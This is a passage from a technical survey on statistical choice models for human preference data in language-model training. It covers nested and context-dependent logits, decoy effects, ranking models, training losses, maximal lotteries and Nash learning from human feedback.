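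Mixtures are hard to fit. The usual method alternates between guessing each person's group and re-estimating each group's scores, and it can end at a poor fit. The data must also be varied enough. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander cite a 2018 proof by Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins that learning even a half-and-half mixture of two logits requires choices from sets of two different sizes if the analyst knows nothing about the items' features.

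A nested logit puts similar responses into groups called nests. For a response $y$ in nest $N$,

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{V_N^{\lambda}}{\sum_M V_M^{\lambda}} \cdot \frac{e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{V_N}, \qquad V_N = \sum_{y' \in N \cap S} e^{r(y')/\lambda}$$

The first factor is the probability of choosing the nest, and the second is the probability of choosing $y$ within it. The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the formula is an ordinary logit. If "cat" and "feline" share a nest and all three words have equal scores, the probability of "dog" is $1/(1+2^\lambda)$. This is 33% when $\lambda = 1$ and 41% when $\lambda = 0.5$, and it approaches 50% as $\lambda$ approaches 0. The nested logit is also a random utility model, so it satisfies regularity.

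When both responses come from the same nest, their log-odds equal the score difference divided by $\lambda$. People should therefore choose between similar responses more decisively than the score difference alone would imply, and Bakshi and colleagues found this pattern in Chatbot Arena. Their factor of 1.37 for versions of one model corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.73. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab, so people chose more decisively between more closely related models, as a model with nests within nests requires.

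If the same $\lambda$ applied to larger sets, an unrelated model of equal strength would get 38% of choices against two versions of one model, instead of the 33% the logit predicts. Its log-odds against either version would rise by 0.19. The AI judges in Bakshi and colleagues' three-answer test showed a smaller shift, 0.10 across all prompts and 0.03 within prompts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 1.37 comes from human votes on pairs.

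A correction of this kind needs little data. Bakshi and colleagues added four to six parameters to Bradley-Terry and predicted held-out votes better than statistical models with hundreds of parameters, though most of the gain came from modelling ties. Plain scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and the correction roughly halved that error. When they applied the fitted correction to newer models, any gain in predicting head-to-head odds was too small to establish.

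The developer has to choose the nests from outside information, such as which model wrote each response or how similar the wording is. If every pair had its own multiplier, the developer could not distinguish the effects of the multipliers from those of the scores. Responses may not divide neatly into nests. If A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common, no grouping fits all three relationships.

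### An effect for every pair of alternatives

The context-dependent model, which Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander use in their test of IIA, can break regularity. It gives every ordered pair of items a parameter $u_{xz}$, the effect of $z$'s presence on the appeal of $x$:

$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{z \in S \setminus x} u_{xz}\big)}{\sum_{y \in S} \exp\big(\sum_{z \in S \setminus y} u_{yz}\big)}$$

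If $u_{xz} = -r(z)$ for every $x$, the model reduces to a multinomial logit, because each item lowers the appeal of every other item by its own score.

Suppose people like responses A and B equally, and neither affects the other's appeal, so $u_{AB} = u_{BA} = 0$. The developer adds D, a copy of A with an obvious error. D raises A's appeal by 1 and leaves B's unchanged, while A and B each lower D's appeal by 1, for a total of −2. The choice probabilities are then proportional to $e^1$, $e^0$ and $e^{-2}$, or 2.72, 1 and 0.14. A's share rises from 50% to about 71%, B's falls to 26%, and D gets under 4%. A logit that gave D a score of −2 and the others zero would instead predict that A's share falls to 47%.

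The context-dependent model approximates a fully general one, in which each item can have a different score in every choice set. That score splits into the item's own appeal, an effect from each other item in the set, an effect from each pair of other items, and so on. The logit keeps only the item's own appeal, and the context-dependent model adds the effects of single items. With ten items, the logit has 9 free parameters, the context-dependent model 89 and the general model 4,097.

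To save parameters, Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander also give each item $x$ two short vectors of length $r$. The vector $t_x$ describes how other items affect $x$, and $c_x$ describes how $x$ affects them, so that $u_{xz} = c_z \cdot t_x$. This takes $2nr$ numbers for $n$ items, so 100 items with vectors of length 4 need 800 numbers instead of 9,900.

They prove that the data determine the full model if they include choices from every set of each of two different sizes, at least one of which is neither two nor $n$. Choices from pairs alone don't determine the effects, as the decoy example shows. In pairwise data, A would beat D 88% of the time, B would beat D 73% of the time, and A and B would be tied. Many sets of effects fit those figures. The usual remedy is a small penalty on large parameters, which makes $u_{xz}$ half the log-odds of $x$ beating $z$. The fitted model then predicts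 that A is chosen 59% of the time when all three responses are shown. That prediction comes from the penalty, because models that predict 30% or 71% would fit the pairs equally well.

The model does well on a task in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. The choice depends on the other photographs, since a beach is the odd one out beside two mountains but not beside a mountain and another beach. On a dataset with 120 photographs and 3,355 choices, the version with short vectors predicted held-out choices better than a logit or a mixed logit. Every set had three photographs, so the researchers needed a penalty here too.

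### From choices to rankings

Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander apply the context-dependent model at each round of a ranking, as Plackett-Luce does with the logit. They call the result contextual repeated selection (CRS). If $S_i$ is the set of items still unranked at round $i$, the probability of a ranking is

$$P(x_1 \succ \dots \succ x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{z \in S_i \setminus x_i} u_{x_i z}\big)}{\sum_{y \in S_i} \exp\big(\sum_{z \in S_i \setminus y} u_{yz}\big)}$$

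With the effects from the decoy example, 72% of rankings put A above B when D is present, compared with 50% when A and B are the only alternatives. People with fixed tastes would put A above B half the time in both cases.

Rankings suit this model because each one contains choices from sets of several sizes. A dataset needs at least $n$ rankings to meet the condition for determining the full model, and on the order of $n (\log n)^2$ are enough with high probability. For $\ell$ rankings, Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander prove that the expected squared error is at most proportional to $n/\ell$ for Plackett-Luce but $n^7/\ell$ for CRS. They suspect the seventh power comes from a weakness in their proof. In simulations, the error scaled roughly as $n^2/\ell$ for the full model and $nr/\ell$ with short vectors.

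They compared the two models on held-out rankings. The table shows the average negative log probability that each model gave to the actual ranking, so lower is better. CRS uses vectors of length 8.

| Rankings | Plackett-Luce | CRS |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi preferences | 14.24 | 13.47 |
| Dublin North election | 8.36 | 7.59 |
| Meath election | 8.46 | 7.56 |
| Nascar races | 113.0 | 102.6 |
| Search results | 12.2 | 9.8 |
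| Ten smaller sets of complete rankings | 5.52 | 5.54 |

*Choosing to Rank* describes the sushi data as 5,000 complete rankings of ten types of sushi. Guessing at random would score 15.10, so CRS improves on guessing by nearly twice as much as Plackett-Luce does. The drop of 0.77 means the typical held-out ranking was about 2.2 times as probable under CRS as under Plackett-Luce. The scores on the search data are less certain, with standard errors of about 1 each. Algorithms produced those rankings. On the ten smaller datasets, CRS brought no gain.

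In the elections, CRS was hardly better than Plackett-Luce at predicting each voter's first choice, but it was better at predicting the next few. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop, and that CRS learns to predict another candidate from the same party.

### Shifting individuals or mixed populations

That explanation doesn't require anyone's preferences to change. A voter who ranks one candidate from a party first probably already liked the party's other candidates. When CRS predicts the second choice, the first choice is missing from the remaining candidates, and its absence provides information about the voter.

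Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues (2023), in *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice*, prove that a model in which the remaining items affect each choice is equivalent to one in which the items already chosen do. The main step is one line. For a fixed list of items,

$$\sum_{z \text{ remaining}} u_{xz} = \sum_{\text{all } z \ne x} u_{xz} - \sum_{z \text{ chosen}} u_{xz}$$

The first sum on the right is the same in every round, so it acts as a fixed score for $x$. The second sum is an effect of the earlier choices with its sign reversed. We therefore can't tell from rankings alone whether removing an item changed a person's preferences or choosing it revealed them.

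Awadelkarim and colleagues tested this kind of model on San Francisco families' rankings of kindergarten programmes, training on 5,115 households from one year and testing on 4,329 from the next. The model predicted first choices no better than a logit with the same information about families and schools, but it predicted later choices considerably better, even when it used only the first choice as context. For example, families who put a special education programme first were much more likely to list another. A nested logit with nests for programme types brought only a marginal gain, because removing one programme from a large nest barely changes the probabilities of the rest.

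The confusion matters when a developer uses the fitted model to predict what people would choose from a new set. In the earlier population, 60% of people like casual answers and 40% like formal ones, and everyone ranks two casual answers and one formal answer. Those who rank one casual answer first always rank the other second, so the formal answer never wins when it is left against one casual answer. With enough data, CRS would therefore predict that casual beats formal nearly 100% of the time in a new pair, although the true figure is 60%.

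The same fit would imply that adding a second casual answer raises the formal answer's share from almost zero to 40%. This looks like a large violation of regularity, even though the population's tastes are fixed. It is a form of the confounding that Tomlinson and colleagues describe, since each person's earlier choices determine which set they face next.

A fairer test would compare CRS with a mixture model in which each person stays in the same group throughout the ranking. Neither ranking study reports this comparison. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander compared CRS with Plackett-Luce and another model built around a single order, and Awadelkarim and colleagues left out mixed logit because it had done no better than ordinary logit in several earlier studies of school choice. CRS's better fit is good evidence against Plackett-Luce but weak evidence that the alternatives shown change people's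 preferences.

### Responses that nobody has seen before

Every ranking in the sushi data contains the same ten items, so each $u_{xz}$ is estimated from thousands of judgements. In text data, every prompt has its own responses, so a model has to calculate the effects from features such as length, tone or a language model's embeddings.

The simplest version, in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020), lets the average features of the set change how much each feature counts. If $f_x$ lists the features of item $x$ and $\bar f_S$ is the average over the set, the score is

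$$u(x \mid S) = f_x \cdot (\theta + A \bar f_S)$$

where $\theta$ holds the usual weights and the matrix $A$ adjusts them. In the paper's example, a diner choosing between a steakhouse and a burger restaurant gives speed and the wine list equal weight. Between two cheap fast-food restaurants, speed counts double and wine not at all. With $d$ features the model has $d(d+1)$ parameters, or 30 for five features.

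Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, replace the fixed formula with neural networks. One of their designs scores each item alone with a function $U_0$, scores it beside each other item with a function $U_1$, and averages the second kind of score:

$$U(x \mid S) = U_0(x) + \frac{1}{|S|-1} \sum_{z \in S \setminus x} U_1(x, z)$$

In their small example, averaging this way gives scores of 0.60 for $a$ and 0.50 for $b$ when the third item is $c$. When $d$ replaces $c$, the scores become 0.40 and 0.55, so the preference between $a$ and $b$ reverses. For text, $U_1$ would have to process two responses at a time, or 36 pairs for a set of nine. Their other design averages the embeddings of all the items first and then scores each item against that average. This takes less computation, but it mixes the effects of individual items with those of larger combinations.

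Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, let the developer limit how many other alternatives can act together. Their network starts with an embedding $a_j$ of each alternative's features and makes a working copy $b_j$. Each layer calculates several summaries $m_1, m_2, \dots$ of the whole set and uses them to adjust every working copy:

$$m_h = \text{mean}_{k \in S}\,\big(w_h \cdot b_k\big), \qquad b_j \leftarrow b_j + \text{mean}_{h}\,\big(m_h \, \phi_h(a_j)\big)$$

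The network learns the weights $w_h$ and the functions $\phi_h$ separately for each layer. Each layer multiplies by one more average over the set, so one layer allows only effects from single alternatives. Two layers also allow effects from pairs. For example, a short and a long answer together could make a medium-length one more appealing. Listing the alternatives in a different order doesn't change their scores.

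Zhang and colleagues tested DeepHalo on 81,086 journeys in London and 275,609 hotel bookings on Expedia. In the table, RUMnet is a neural model in which an alternative's appeal isn't affected by the other alternatives, and TCNet is a transformer that allows all such effects at once. The figures are again minus the average log-probability of held-out choices.

| Data | Logit | RUMnet | TCNet | DeepHalo |
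|---|---|---|---|---|
| London travel | 0.864 | 0.683 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Expedia hotels | 2.624 | 2.578 | 2.534 | 2.526 |

DeepHalo assigned the actual choice about 4% more probability than RUMnet did on the London data and 5% more on Expedia. Most of DeepHalo's improvement over the logit on the London data came from using features more flexibly, which RUMnet also does.

Effects from at most two other alternatives seem to be enough in one real dataset. On shopping trips in San Francisco, a DeepHalo model limited to such effects fitted almost as well as one without a limit (1.534 against 1.533, where lower is better). Training an ordinary network first and then deleting its higher-order effects gave a worse fit of 1.607, so the developer has to set the limit before training. However, Tomlinson and colleagues traced apparent context effects in the San Francisco data to differences between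 travellers, so the simple pattern may be a result of confounding.

The effects that DeepHalo reports need the same caution. In an example with invented market shares, shoppers almost always choose Pepsi over Coke and usually choose 7-Up over Sprite, but split evenly between colas and other drinks. The fitted model shows Pepsi lowering Coke's appeal relative to 7-Up. But a population with fixed tastes would produce exactly the same market shares if half of the shoppers wanted a cola and nearly all of that half preferred Pepsi. Adding Pepsi would then take Coke's customers without changing how much anyone likes Coke.

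### Models that read two responses together

A developer can also drop the single score and train a model that takes both responses to a prompt as input and returns the probability that a person prefers the first. Such a model can represent cycles and use details that matter only in comparison, such as a fact that one answer omits. The developer can run the model with the responses in both orders and average the results to keep the order from affecting the prediction.

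The blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims introduced in 2016, gives each item $x$ an attack vector $t_x$ and a defence vector $c_x$, and $x$ beats $y$ with probability $\sigma(t_x \cdot c_y - t_y \cdot c_x)$. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander point out that this is the context-dependent model restricted to pairs. With suitable two-dimensional vectors, each item becomes a point on a circle, and the log-odds of one item beating another are the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three items spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time.

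Bakshi and colleagues tried blade-chest and a related general preference model on Chatbot Arena votes, and neither predicted held-out votes much better than plain scores. Both models used one set of vectors per chatbot, averaged over all its answers, so cycles between individual answers could still exist. The result still suggests that a developer should look for cycles before fitting a model that can represent them.

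Even a well-fitted pairwise model gives the same probability of A being ranked above B whatever other responses the annotator saw. Suppose half the rankings include a flawed copy of A as the third response, and in these annotators rank A above B 72% of the time. The other half include a flawed copy of B, and the figure falls to 28%. A pairwise model trained on all these rankings learns the average, 50%, and so misses the effect of the third response. To represent that effect, the model must also take the third response as input.

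A developer could train a language model with the usual logit loss to read the whole set of responses at once and score each one. The scores would probably depend on the order of the responses as well as their content, so the developer would need to shuffle the responses during training. Each score would also apply only within its own set, so the developer would still have to decide what to optimise when the policy writes a single response.

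### Ranked choice preference optimization

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) trains a policy directly on choices from larger sets, as DPO does on pairs. Its framework, ranked choice preference optimization, accepts any choice model whose probabilities depend on the set only through the rewards of the responses in it. Such a model can't capture effects of resemblance, because a flawed copy of response A and an unrelated response with the same reward must have the same effect on the probability of choosing A.

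Write $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \rho(y)$ for DPO's implicit reward. When an annotator picks $y_w$ as the best response in $S$, the logit version of the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat r(y_w)}}{\sum_{y \in S} e^{\hat r(y)}}$$

If the annotator also ranks the runner-up, the loss adds a second term for that choice from the remaining responses, as in Plackett-Luce.

The other version uses a Mallows-type model, in which there is one central order and rankings become exponentially less likely the further they are from it. Let $d(y,S)$ be the number of responses in $S$ that the central order places above $y$, and let $\phi$ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how noisy the choices are. Then

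$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{\phi^{d(y,S)}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{|S|-1}}$$

Suppose the central order is A, B, C and $\phi = 0.5$. When the choice is between A and C, the odds of A over C are 1 to 0.5, or 2:1. When B is also present, C has two responses above it instead of one, so the odds become 1 to 0.25, or 4:1. The odds depend on the set, which violates Luce's IIA. In general, if $m$ responses in the set lie between $x$ and a lower-ranked $y$, the odds of $x$ over $y$ are $(1/\phi)^{m+1}$.

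The higher-ranked of two responses is more probable in every set that contains both, so their order never changes. Regularity also holds, because a new response can only raise $d$ and add a term to the denominator, so the model can't represent a decoy that makes its target more popular. The model does allow a narrow kind of choice-set dependence, in which intermediate responses widen the gap between better and worse ones.

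To turn this into a loss, Tang and Feng take minus the log-probability and drop the denominator, which doesn't depend on the policy. That leaves $-\log\phi$ times the number of responses whose implicit reward is higher than the chosen one's. A count has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth version:

$$-\log \phi(x) \sum_{y \in S \setminus y_w} \sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y_w)\big)$$

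They estimate $\phi(x)$ separately for each prompt, and prompts with less noise get more weight.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way and measured how often an AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred its answers to those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks. The middle column adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training method | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
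|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Mallows, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Logit, best only | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Mallows, best only | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Logit, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

The Mallows version with the top two responses beat DPO by 12.8 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 0.7 points after the adjustment for length, so longer answers probably account for much of the 12.8-point gap. About two-thirds of that gap also appeared when the Mallows loss used only pairs, which have no third response to model. Ranking the top two responses instead of just the best helped the Mallows version on all three measures, but made little difference to the logit. With Gemma-2-9B-it, the Mallows version won more often than DPO on AlpacaEval (59.8% against 56.1%), less often after the length adjustment (55.6%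 against 58.0%), and about equally often on Arena-Hard.

Tang and Feng generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with an existing reward model, not human annotators. The reward model scores each response separately, so its ranking of two responses can't depend on a third. The experiment therefore compares training losses and doesn't test whether the Mallows model describes how people's choices depend on the alternatives shown.

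### Choosing a model

The choice of model should follow from what the data can determine and what the tests found.

| Data and test results | Model to try |
|---|---|
| One pair per prompt | Bradley-Terry |
| Many pairs per prompt, with more cycles than noise explains | A model that reads both responses |
| Full rankings, with no excess reversals in the swap test | One score per response, fitted to all pairs |
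| Best choices only, with similar responses splitting votes | Nested logit, or a mixture if the data identify annotators |
| Full rankings, with excess reversals in the swap test | Feature-based effects of single alternatives |
| A small, fixed list of items in many randomly assigned sets | The context-dependent model |

For a fixed list, the number of parameters grows with the number of items. Twenty items need 19 parameters in a logit and 379 in the full context-dependent model. Since the error bounds grow with the number of parameters and shrink with the number of observed choices, the larger model needs very roughly twenty times as much data for similar accuracy. Short vectors reduce the number of parameters only if their length is less than about half the number of items.

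A developer working with text could use the roughly two thousand rankings from a swap test to estimate interactions among a handful of features, such as length, tone and whether there is an obvious error. A model with five features has 30 parameters. A neural model such as DeepHalo makes more sense with tens of thousands of judgements, and even then the developer should start with effects from single alternatives and add effects from pairs only if they improve predictions.

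The developer should test those predictions on choice sets they assigned at random. Tomlinson and colleagues warn that a model can learn a false context effect and still predict better on held-out data if that data has the same confounding. A stricter test holds out whole kinds of choice set. For example, the developer could train the model on rankings where A and B appear with one type of third response, then have it predict their order when they appear with another type. If the richer model does no better on this test than fixed scores, the developer has no reason to give up the simpler model.

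## Choosing a training target when preferences depend on the set

A context-dependent model gives a response a score that depends on the other responses in the set, but an assistant usually shows its user a single response. Before training a policy, the developer has to decide which set's preferences to train towards, or whether to use a target other than a score.

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how to recover a deposit from a landlord who has stopped replying. Response A is three friendly sentences that suggest a written request. Response B takes half a page and also gives the legal deadline for returning deposits. Annotators rank A and B either alone or with a third response. C is badly organised but opens with the deadline, and D is a copy of A that breaks off mid-sentence. Imagine these results:

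| Third response shown | Annotators who rank A above B |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| C | 40% |
| D | 65% |

### Four ways to get one ranking

The developer can average over a reference set, meaning a fixed collection of alternatives against which to judge every response. The scores in a context-dependent model aren't comparable across sets, because adding a constant to every score in one set leaves the choices unchanged. Choice probabilities are comparable, so a response's target score could be

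$$T_q(y) = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim q}\big[P(y \mid S \cup \{y\})\big]$$

where $q$ is a distribution over sets of other responses. With one other response in each set, this is the Borda count.

This target assumes the developer knows which alternatives matter, and the ranking can change with them. If a share $c$ of the reference sets for the tenant's question contains C and the rest contain D, the average share of annotators who rank A above B is $0.65 - 0.25c$, so B overtakes A once $c$ exceeds 60%. A fixed reference set also goes out of date, because once the policy beats nearly all the old responses, good and better answers get nearly the same score. Halpern and colleagues also mention the criticism that Borda-style averages can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

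Another option is to match the set that users will see. If a product shows two drafts side by side, annotators can judge pairs of drafts generated by its own model. This assumes that the product's later sets will resemble the pairs annotators judged, even though training changes the model that generates them. If the product shows one response, the user has nothing to choose between, so the developer has to rely on separate ratings or outcomes, such as whether the tenant got the deposit back.

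Separate ratings depend on people being able to judge a response without comparing it with another. As with the music dictionaries, raters may overlook something that is hard to judge alone, such as the deadline missing from A. A list of facts that a good answer should contain would help, but whoever writes the list has to know which facts to include.

The most cautious training target keeps only the preferences that hold in every set tested. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed a rule of this kind for judging people's welfare from inconsistent choices. Under their rule, $x$ is unambiguously better than $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. They prove that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

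The rule never produces a cycle if the data include choices from every finite set. Suppose $a$ were unambiguously better than $b$, $b$ better than $c$, and $c$ better than $a$. Offered all three, the person would have to choose one, but under the rule they would never choose $b$ when $a$ is available, $c$ when $b$ is available, or $a$ when $c$ is available. If the data include only pairwise choices, the rule can cycle because there is no choice from all three to contradict it.

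The rule can leave many options unranked. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person chooses $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$, but picks $a$ when all three are available. The rule puts $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, but it can't rank $a$ against $c$ because the person has chosen each when the other was available.

A developer with many annotators would have to relax "never", for example by keeping a preference if a majority holds it in every set. The relaxed rule no longer guarantees that there are no cycles, because the majority preferences may form one. In the deposit example, it leaves A and B unranked. Dropping the pair from the data doesn't make their scores equal, because the reward model still scores both responses using what it learned from other data. The developer could instead label the pair as a tie. If the reward model then gives A and B equal scores, RLHF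 keeps their relative probability the same as in the reference policy.

Testing more sets can only remove preferences, and few would remain after testing enough strange third responses. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst exclude some choices, such as those made when a person was confused or manipulated, but they want the analyst to state these exclusions openly and justify them by objective criteria where possible. The developer therefore has to decide which shifts are mistakes.

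### When a shift is reasonable

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we can't tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing the person's objectives, values or norms. In his example, a dinner guest takes nothing when only one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. Adding the second apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, but the guest is following a rule of politeness in both cases.

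An older example, from Luce and Raiffa in 1957, has a different explanation. A diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when frog's legs are also available. The diner doesn't want frog's legs, but infers from seeing them on the menu that the cook probably knows how to prepare steak.

The guest's reason depends on the second apple being in the basket, but the diner has learned something about the steak that would still be true if someone were ordering for a friend who never saw the menu. An annotator is like someone ordering for a friend, because the user sees only the response that the policy produces. So when a third response shifts an annotator's preference, the developer can ask whether the reason for the shift would still apply to a user who never saw that response.

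Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that even the attraction effect can be a sensible response to uncertainty. They model a person choosing among gambles, each with a probability of winning and a prize. The person makes a noisy estimate of each gamble's value and also notices which probabilities and prizes are larger. The model combines both kinds of evidence and picks the gamble with the highest expected value.

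A simplified version of the model shows why a decoy matters. Suppose the qualities of options A, B and a decoy D are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a person can tell only that B is better than D. B's expected quality is then 2/3 and A's is 1/2, so B is the better choice. If the person could measure each quality exactly, D wouldn't help them choose between A and B. In the full model, preferences don't reverse when the value estimates are free of noise. When the estimates are noisy, using them together with the comparisons leads to higher-value choices on average than using the estimates alone.

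Howes and colleagues compared the model with an experiment by Wedell, in which people chose between gambles such as an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. The decoy was either a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble, or a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second. About 20% of choices reversed depending on the decoy. The fitted model reproduced these reversals to within about one percentage point on average, and correctly predicted that a decoy favouring neither gamble would have no effect.

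The argument depends on where the decoy comes from. If D is an independent draw, beating it is evidence that B is good. But if someone made D by damaging a copy of B, B would beat D however good or bad B was, so the win is no evidence about whether B is better than A. Annotators who don't know how D was made may still treat the win as evidence. If B and D are near-copies sampled from one model, the win is some evidence, but weaker than a win over an independent draw.

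*Learning What to Want* defends a rival view, in which the available options change what a person values instead of revealing a stable value. It proposes offering the original pair again after a third option has reversed someone's preference. The new preference should remain if the person has learned something lasting, but the old one should return if value depends on the context. The paper argues that existing evidence favours context dependence, because experimenters can produce context effects repeatedly. However, people might also revert because they have forgotten what they learned from the third option.

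The stakes for any single choice may be small. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) found that the attraction effect persisted when choices had consequences but disappeared when one option was worth much more than the other. Training can still magnify a small error if the penalty for drifting from the reference policy is weak.

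### Correcting or keeping the shift

When annotators see the truncated copy D, support for A rises from 55% to 65%. The case for correcting this shift is strong, because the flaw in D is irrelevant to whether A or B would help the tenant more, and the tenant will never see D. The developer could discard the rankings that included D or use a fitted model to remove D's effect.

The shift caused by C looks more like the diner's. C may have alerted annotators to a deadline that A omits, and the omission matters just as much to a tenant who sees only A. If so, correcting the figure from 40% back to 55% would make the judgement less informed, and the developer should keep the shift and rank B first.

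But C is also a clumsy response with the same key fact as B, so it may have acted as a decoy for B. To separate the two explanations, the developer could tell a new group of annotators about the deadline and show them only A and B. If about 40% prefer A, the deadline information explains the shift. If 55% prefer A, the presence of C probably explains it. A figure in between would suggest that both contributed.

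Annotators can reasonably let the other responses in a set affect their choice, but some of these effects shouldn't carry over to a user who sees only one response. For example, an annotator might choose a cautious answer because it adds variety to a set that already has two bolder ones. That reason doesn't apply when the user sees only the cautious answer.

There is also an argument for leaving all the shifts in, because every correction relies on the developer's view of which reasons count. A developer who prefers long answers, for example, may be quick to call a shift towards short ones a bias. The developer should therefore save the original labels so that others can train without the correction and compare the results.

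### Lotteries instead of scores

Some methods don't need a single score for each response. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. Let $M(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. A distribution $p$ is a maximal lottery if, for every other distribution $q$,

$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0$$

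If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks that response. Otherwise it randomizes among several. In the example used earlier to test near-copies, 64% of people preferred a to b, 64% preferred b to c, and 55% preferred c to a, so the margins are 0.28, 0.28 and 0.10. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery picks a and c 42% of the time each and b 15% of the time. The lottery's expected margin against any single response is zero.

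Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to policies. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The target is

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

One possible target is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which neither policy can gain by changing only its own responses. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the reference policy, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. Developers approach the equilibrium through self-play, training a policy against its own responses or those of earlier versions.

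*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* compares such a policy with RLHF on a question about favourite colours. In the simulated population, 40% of people rank red above green and green above blue, while the other 60% rank blue above red and red above green. The researchers generated 2,048 pairwise choices from these rankings and used them to train copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, some with RLHF and others with a self-play method.

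When the data included only red and blue, the RLHF and self-play policies both almost always answered blue, the majority's choice. When the researchers added green, the RLHF policy switched to red almost every time, while the self-play policy stayed with blue. Red has the highest Borda count because all five people prefer it to green. With preferences that formed a cycle, the self-play policy gave each colour about a third of the time, and the RLHF policy settled on green, although nothing in the preferences favoured it.

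Maximal lotteries can still change when a third response is added. If people choose only between a and b in the earlier cycle, the lottery always picks a. Adding c gives b a 15% chance of being picked. In the experiment, the lottery would pick blue with or without a third colour, because blue beat both other colours.

Another argument for Nash learning is that it has a better worst-case guarantee on users' average reward than RLHF without a drift penalty. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Gölz and colleagues for users whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and whose choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, where $\eta$ measures how closely choices follow rewards. When $\eta$ is large, the best achievable average reward is, in the worst case, about $\eta/2$ times the Nash policy's. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For RLHF without a drift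 penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about $\eta$ and could grow as fast as $\eta^2$.

All these methods take pairwise preferences as given, so they don't correct labels that change with the third response shown. In the deposit example, if annotators always see D, A beats B by 65% to 35% and the lottery picks A, but if they always see C, it picks B. The simulated people in the colour experiment had fixed rankings, so adding green changed the mix of comparisons but not anyone's preference between red and blue. The paper questions whether showing people pairs of sentences reveals what they prefer.

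### When cycles defeat every reward model

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward model can match the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Matching the majority only requires giving the response most people prefer the higher score, whatever formula links scores to probabilities. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a developer only needs to check triples.

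Cycles are fairly rare with three responses. When Liu and colleagues drew the population's shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of draws produced a cycle. But they prove that, for a fixed panel of at least three labellers, the probability of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. The proof covers labellers who rank at random and those who follow a Plackett-Luce model whose exponentiated scores stay within fixed limits.

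The cycles in that part of the proof come from asking only a few people to rank many responses of similar quality. The wider population's preferences aren't cyclic under Plackett-Luce, because the share of people who prefer one response to another follows Bradley-Terry exactly, so a reward model can represent the population perfectly. A much larger panel would reveal the true order, unless some responses were exactly tied, but a small panel's majority votes can misrepresent it. Lasting disagreement can still produce real cycles, as in the population split equally among three opposed rankings.

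A cycle also needn't affect the best response. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. The Nash policy always gives the fourth. It mixes responses only when none beats all the others, and then it mixes at least three if there are no ties.

Most reward models turn a response into an embedding and then calculate a score from it. The cycles a reward model encounters therefore depend on which responses it gives different embeddings. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (June 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The embedding loss is the error from giving different responses the same embedding. The agreement cost is the error that remains because no set of scores can fit the preferences between the embeddings.

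In the paper's example, two-thirds of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two-thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two-thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. An embedding that treats $y_1$ and $y_3$ as identical hides this cycle. $y_1$ beats $y_2$ two-thirds of the time and $y_3$ beats it one-third of the time, which averages to an even split that equal scores fit perfectly. An embedding that separates all three responses reveals the cycle, but the best scores are still equal. The total error is about 0.057 per pair of different responses with either embedding, and separating the responses only moves it from embedding loss to agreement cost.

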